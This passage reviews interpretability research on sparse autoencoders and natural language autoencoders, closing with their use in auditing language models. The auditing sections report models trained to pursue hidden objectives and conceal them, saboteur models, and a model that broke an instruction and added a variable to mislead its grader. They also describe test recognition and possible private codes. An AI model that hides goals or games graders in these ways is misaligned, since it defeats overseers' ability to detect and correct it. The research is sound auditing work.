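Since absorption comes from the training objective, changing the objective might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design that trains several nested SAEs at once, like Russian dolls. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses them all. Each must rebuild the activation by itself. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, training minimises

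$$\sum_{m} \Big( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \Big)$$

Suppose the smallest SAE contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "short". If the first latent does not activate on "short", the smallest SAE has a squared error of 2, because it misses both $s$ and $h$. If the latent activates, the error falls to 1. Training therefore favors activating the general latent on "short", which leaves only $h$ for the specific latent to add.

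Matryoshka SAEs have done well on SAEBench, a suite of eight tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used these tests to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The last column shows where Matryoshka SAEs did best with roughly 40 to 200 active latents, the usual range.

| Test | What it measures | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction | No |
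| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a latent's description when it activates | No |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a labelled concept | Yes |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter concept other latents take over | Yes |
| RAVEL | Editing one fact about a name without changing others | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal | Repairing a biased classifier by deleting latents | Yes |
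| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | Yes |
| Unlearning | Removing hazardous biology knowledge while keeping other knowledge | No |

Reconstruction and sparsity predicted the practical scores poorly. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on reconstruction. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst, but with more than 200 active latents it was the best at detecting a concept with a single latent. Larger SAEs generally had better reconstruction and more interpretable latents, but most types did worse on absorption and at repairing biased classifiers as they grew. Matryoshka SAEs were an exception, as their absorption got only slightly worse and they generally improved at repairing classifiers.

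We should treat some of these wins cautiously. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 data sets. One check used synthetic data and a perfect SAE, which had the true directions and exact strengths of 4,096 features. The test for removing spurious correlations ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how well the SAEs recovered the true features. When Chanin deleted 500 latents at a time, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

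Chanin recommends against using either test, so two of the five Matryoshka wins are doubtful. Sparse probing was more reliable and did track how well SAEs recovered true features, although it was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. The audit didn't cover the absorption test, where Matryoshka SAEs have a clear advantage with a good explanation.

Synthetic tests of Matryoshka SAEs have given conflicting results. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a data set of 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Of the five SAE types they tested, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types on the same data with their own training settings, and Matryoshka came last. Training details evidently matter a lot, so it is hard to credit a result to the design alone.

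An SAE that outperforms other SAEs may still do worse than other methods. Karvonen and colleagues note that baselines without SAEs do better on several of the eight tasks.

### SAEs that disagree with each other

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

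Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M with the same data but different random seeds shared only 42% of their roughly 32,000 latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. SAEs agreed more when they were trained longer and less when they had more latents. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs.

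The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A user who needs a particular concept may therefore find a good latent for it in one SAE and none in another that differs only in its random initialization.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses. SAEs could disagree because training stops at different imperfect solutions, and better methods might fix this. But some disagreement may remain even with perfect training. For example, one SAE could divide mathematics into algebra and geometry, and another into school and university topics, and neither would be wrong. Matryoshka training does not guarantee agreement either, according to *Attribution-Guided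 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### A few very large activations

Delisle and Tan (2026) identified another reason why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Language models produce extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values concentrated 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

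A single dominant direction in a model's activations can make a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction look better than it is. If one direction has 99% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance, the SAE still explains 99.7% of the total. One study found a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

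The dominant direction also distorts which latents seem important. Suppose it is $(1, 0)$. An SAE can represent it with one latent, or with two latents at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, whose second coordinates cancel when both are active. Deleting either one leaves a large error in the second coordinate and damages the model's predictions, so both latents look important. But many other pairs would work equally well, and each training run can learn a different one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run.

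Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction also fell by up to 34%.

The remedy changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model when the researchers trained probes on 20 latents for four text classification tasks. Results on individual tasks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. Agreement across all latents, rather than just the most important ones, remained between 44% and 68%.

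Steering improved more. Editing five latents to switch a model between "is" and "are" succeeded 37.5% of the time in Pythia-1.4B, up from 0%. The success rate rose to only 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations probably explain little of the earlier negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues' main detection study, DeepMind's test on harmful requests and the AxBench steering comparison all used Gemma 2 models. Of the ten models, these had the least dominant directions, and their most important latents already recurred in most runs.

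### Would a perfect dictionary be enough?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on synthetic activations that were sums of separate feature directions, as SAE theory assumes, and none recovered the features perfectly. SAEs can also lose information in reconstruction, and their fixed encoders can misread new combinations of concepts (the amortisation gap). Fixing these faults might not be enough to make the features useful, because the categories people care about may not be single features.

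In an example from Chanin's audit, a person thinks of "the letter L" as one concept, but a model may have one feature for capital "L" and another for small "l". A perfect SAE would then have a latent for each and no single latent for the letter. This case is easy to handle because a probe can combine the two latents.

"Harmful request" may be a much fuzzier category, as Smith and colleagues suggested, and may depend on hundreds of signs. Even if each sign had a perfect latent, a probe limited to 16 latents would miss most of the signs, and a probe that used the latents for all of them would need more labeled examples.

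Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as they added latents. This is one of the strongest clues, but we would expect it both if the categories are fuzzy and if an SAE has split and absorbed a concept that the model represents with one feature.

Three experiments could help separate the explanations. The first would extend Chanin's synthetic tests. Researchers could define categories that depend on 1, 10 or 100 known features, then train probes with few labels on raw activations, on a trained SAE's latents and on a perfect SAE's latents. If only the perfect latents beat the raw activations, the problem is SAE training. If even the perfect latents do no better, improving SAEs won't help with that kind of category. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results suggest the first outcome for single features, because sparse coding with the true directions detected them well in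 new combinations while SAEs did not, but fuzzy categories haven't been tested.

A second experiment could use real models and SAEs from many training runs. If a concept has its own feature but one SAE missed it, the best latent from ten SAEs should often match the concept much better than the best latent from one. If the concept is a fuzzy category, the extra SAEs should help little. The researchers would need to choose the latent on one set of examples and test it on another, because with more latents to choose from, a good match is more likely to occur by chance.

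The third would break a category into parts. People could label the same requests separately for dangerous topic, request for instructions and fictional setting, and researchers could look for a latent that detects each part. Finding good latents for the parts but not for harmfulness as a whole would support the fuzzy-category explanation. If a linear probe detects a narrow part easily and no latent does, the SAE has probably missed or absorbed a feature it should have learned.

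## Finding problems nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. This is hard to test, because someone has to know the right answer to judge whether a search has found it. To check their results, researchers have relied on flaws they came across in their own data, associations that held up in new texts, and models that colleagues had trained to misbehave in secret.

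### Errors in data sets

Smith and colleagues found a flaw of this kind before their main test on harmful requests. They looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of these seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A classifier could have scored well on these data by treating every question as safe.

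The team removed such differences before comparing probes. This also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on new data, so its excellent result is partly due to an SAE. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model that the probe will run on. Because the flaw is in the texts, a developer can inspect them with a small open model that already has SAEs and then train the probe on a larger model.

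Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find two more data problems, then checked whether ordinary classifiers would also have revealed them. The first was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, many of which contained mistakes. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native English speakers had contradicted only 13%, so some of the 25% may be the language models' errors.

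A logistic regression on the raw activations also picked out wrongly labelled sentences. But on the sentences whose labels the majority vote rejected, the single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did much better than the logistic regression. The three were about equally accurate across all the sentences.

These two results fit together if the latent is worse on correctly labelled sentences. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and both classifiers agree with the majority vote on 75% of sentences:

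| | Wrongly labelled sentences | Correctly labelled sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 30% | 90% | 75% |

The logistic regression was trained on the incorrect labels and partly reproduces them. The SAE learned the latent without labels, so the latent's mistakes are less likely to match the labelling errors. This makes a latent useful for checking a data set's labels, even if it is no better as a classifier.

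The second problem was in a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. To reproduce the finding without an SAE, they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and the highest-scoring tokens were again punctuation.

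The same method works for any probe, so people can interpret a classifier without interpretable coordinates. The remaining advantages of SAEs are convenience and detail. Public websites already describe many latents, so people needn't run a probe on millions of tokens. A probe also gives only one score, so if a data set contains several accidental cues, the highest-scoring texts may show only the strongest, while an SAE can have a separate latent for each. Kantamneni and colleagues describe this second advantage as theoretical, and their two examples don't test it because each involved a single problem.

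### Hypotheses from collections of text

Social scientists often want to know which properties of a text go with some outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method for this called HypotheSAEs. It starts with texts whose outcomes are known, such as headlines and their click rates, and has three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
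2. Use L1-regularised regression to select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each selected latent strongly and weakly, and ask it what concept distinguishes them.

Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines about being surprised get more clicks. To test it, a language model marks which texts in a new set contain the concept, and a regression checks whether these marks predict the outcome.

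The researchers proved that a description of a predictive latent will itself be predictive if it matches the latent closely enough. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. They measure how well the latent predicts the outcome by

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

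and proved that

$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[Z=0],\ \Pr[\hat{Z}=0]\big)}$$

where precision and recall measure how often the latent and the concept occur together. Suppose 60% of headlines that activate a latent get many clicks, compared with 40% of the others, so $S(Z)$ is 0.2. The latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines. If precision and recall are both 95%, the formula subtracts about 0.06, and the hypothesis must have a score of at least 0.14. If they are only 80%, the formula subtracts 0.22 and guarantees nothing. A loose description may still turn out to be predictive, but only the test on new texts can show it.

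Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. The outcomes were clicks, star ratings and the speaker's party. The table shows how many hypotheses were statistically significant on new texts, and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome:

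| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Headlines: AUROC | Reviews: variance explained | Speeches: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.69 | 76% | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 0.66 | 58% | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 0.62 | 65% | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 0.65 | 78% | 0.68 |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. The researchers tested each set of 20 hypotheses in one regression, so rewording the same idea did little to raise a method's count. HypoGeniC predicted review ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its strongest hypotheses almost restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal overall. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

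NLParam is the most informative comparison, because it also describes neurons but trains them to predict the outcome rather than to be sparse. Its lower count suggests that sparse features help, although the two methods differ in other ways. BERTopic came closer to HypotheSAEs when the hypotheses to be found were topics. On congressional bills with known topics, its hypotheses matched the true ones with an average F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.67 for HypotheSAEs.

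HypotheSAEs was also fairly cheap. On the speeches it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with almost ten hours and $11 for HypoGeniC, and 15 hours and $70 for NLParam. The other two methods need a language model to read every training text for each hypothesis, so the researchers gave them only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches. All the language models in the comparison date from 2024, so HypotheSAEs' lead over HypoGeniC could have shrunk since.

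HypotheSAEs also found associations that earlier researchers had missed. A previous study of the same headlines had produced five hypotheses, which together predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant when the regression included the earlier five. On the speeches, a longer run produced 33 significant hypotheses, 28 of which added information beyond a well-known list of 300 partisan phrases. These results are good evidence that SAEs can find things other methods overlook, but the associations are not necessarily causal, so mentioning surprise in a headline might not raise its click rate.

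*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by letting researchers account for other variables when they select latents. This matters when an association changes direction depending on another variable, such as topic. If questions attract readers to political stories but put them off sports stories, the two effects could cancel out across the whole collection, and the original method would miss both.

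The texts can also be a model's own answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares several models in this way and finds that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. According to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later version of the same work, Grok 4 also asked users for more context more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 (apparently percentage points). A developer could use such comparisons to notice side effects of training that nobody had thought to test for.

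### A model with a hidden objective

For AI safety, the more important discoveries concern a model's objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which they trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The objective was to do whatever the target model predicted a reward model would score highly. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and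 to hide that it was doing so. Noticing a single bias, such as the one for chocolate, was not enough to win, because a team had to identify the objective behind the biases.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, had only API access to the model, without its activations or training data. The research summary *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* adds that the researchers compared eight auditing techniques once they knew the answer. Analysing the training data and examining SAE latents worked best. Keyword searches also worked, but only for someone who knew what to look for. Getting the model to write as a character other than the assistant had some success too, and required no access to the model's internals. Such a character may share the model's knowledge without having learned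 to conceal it.

The game does not show that the SAE was necessary. The fourth team had neither the activations nor the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of the two. The training data also contained documents that spelled out the motive.

In a follow-up project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data by meaning. That is useful to a developer who has the data, but it would help much less if no document described the flaw,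 or if the flaw came from many small influences across the data.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or cheating on impossible programming tasks. They taught each model its behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

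The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers repeated each investigation 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of target. Stronger training against confession made the models harder to investigate. For those that had learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

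SAEs helped a lot in one case, where the target model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that used only the target's output each succeeded in 15, and one that described activations in words succeeded in 14.

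In another case the agent did not use a good clue from the SAE. The target model faked solutions to programming tasks, and its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The SAEs' poor result may therefore be partly due to a fairly weak investigator. The SAE tool was also limited to latents that were active on 50 general prompts, so it may miss behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

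### Audits of models before release

Developers have also used these methods on models they intended to release. Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their agents were helping with audits of models such as Claude 4. In one demonstration, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model it was auditing recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by questioning the model.

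Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarm about the harmless models. This is encouraging for audits in general, but the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and the result does not show how much any interpretability tool contributed.

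OpenAI has used SAE latents to look for the causes of misbehaviour. Its earlier approach compared a misbehaving model with a closely related normal one, selected the latents whose activation differed most, and then tested whether they affected the behaviour. Testing every latent would take too much compute, so the search could miss an important latent whose activation had changed only slightly. The approach also requires a suitable pair of models. OpenAI's newer approach uses attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output, so an investigator can look for causes in a single model.

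Reading the latents is laborious for long conversations. Dozens or hundreds of an SAE's latents are active on each token, so a transcript of 5,000 tokens with 100 active latents per token produces half a million entries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs, which are meant to describe a whole turn instead of each token.

### Turning activations into text and back

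The natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids lists of latents altogether. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a short text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $h$ the original activation, training minimises

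$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

where $z$ is the explanation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a better reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. The NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60–80% when training was finished.

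The two copies might still have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader cannot see. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

NLAs do not need monosemantic features. They describe activations in sentences, which can express combinations that nobody has listed, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed list of latents. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic wanted to know why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the answer began, the NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training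 examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

An audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model had used a macro to complete a task after being told not to, and had added a variable to its code stating that it had not used one. Its written output gave no reason, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

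Auditors also use NLAs to check whether a model recognises a safety test, since a model that does may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of destructive actions while coding, the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of such recognition in 16% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

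There is no direct way to verify these figures, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they moved in the expected direction. The figures fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating its situation as a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. The figures are better for comparing tests than as exact rates. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected test recognition less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear probe might do the same job. Once auditors know they want to measure test recognition, they can collect labelled examples to train one.

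### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with different sets of tools. They trained the NLA and an SAE only on general data, without the invented documents about reward models.

Anthropic reports that an agent with an NLA and no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any set-up. It had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In a typical successful attempt with the NLA, the agent got the model to display a bias and then found an explanation that described the behaviour as a known bias of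 reward models.

A success rate of 12–15% is low for one audit, but an agent can repeat the attempt. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 75% of the time, compared with about 26% if the chance is 3%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

Several choices may have favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study, whereas the SAE learned its latents from general text. This advantage is partly fair, since an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy. But the researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. When NLAs were trained at a later layer, their outputs mentioned specific biases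 but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an NLA can provide in plain words.

Whether an NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave no benefit. When they could search all the data, they did worse, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages and looked mainly there. An NLA helped in that case. It mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours with their cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found in any set-up.

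### False claims and high costs

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

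An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The verbaliser is a language model, and it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. It may also be unable to express some information. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, might be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods could detect it. SAEs are less flexible, but their encoder is a simple calculation that is much less able to add information missing from the activation.

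For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the explanations as a source of hypotheses and test them by other means, some of which use SAEs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. The researchers then traced the influence of individual SAE features on the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the feature for the calculator's result did.

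The computation NLAs require limits how widely developers can use them. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and many real audits involve them. SAEs and linear probes need far less computation per token, so developers could use them to scan a whole transcript and choose passages for an NLA to explain.
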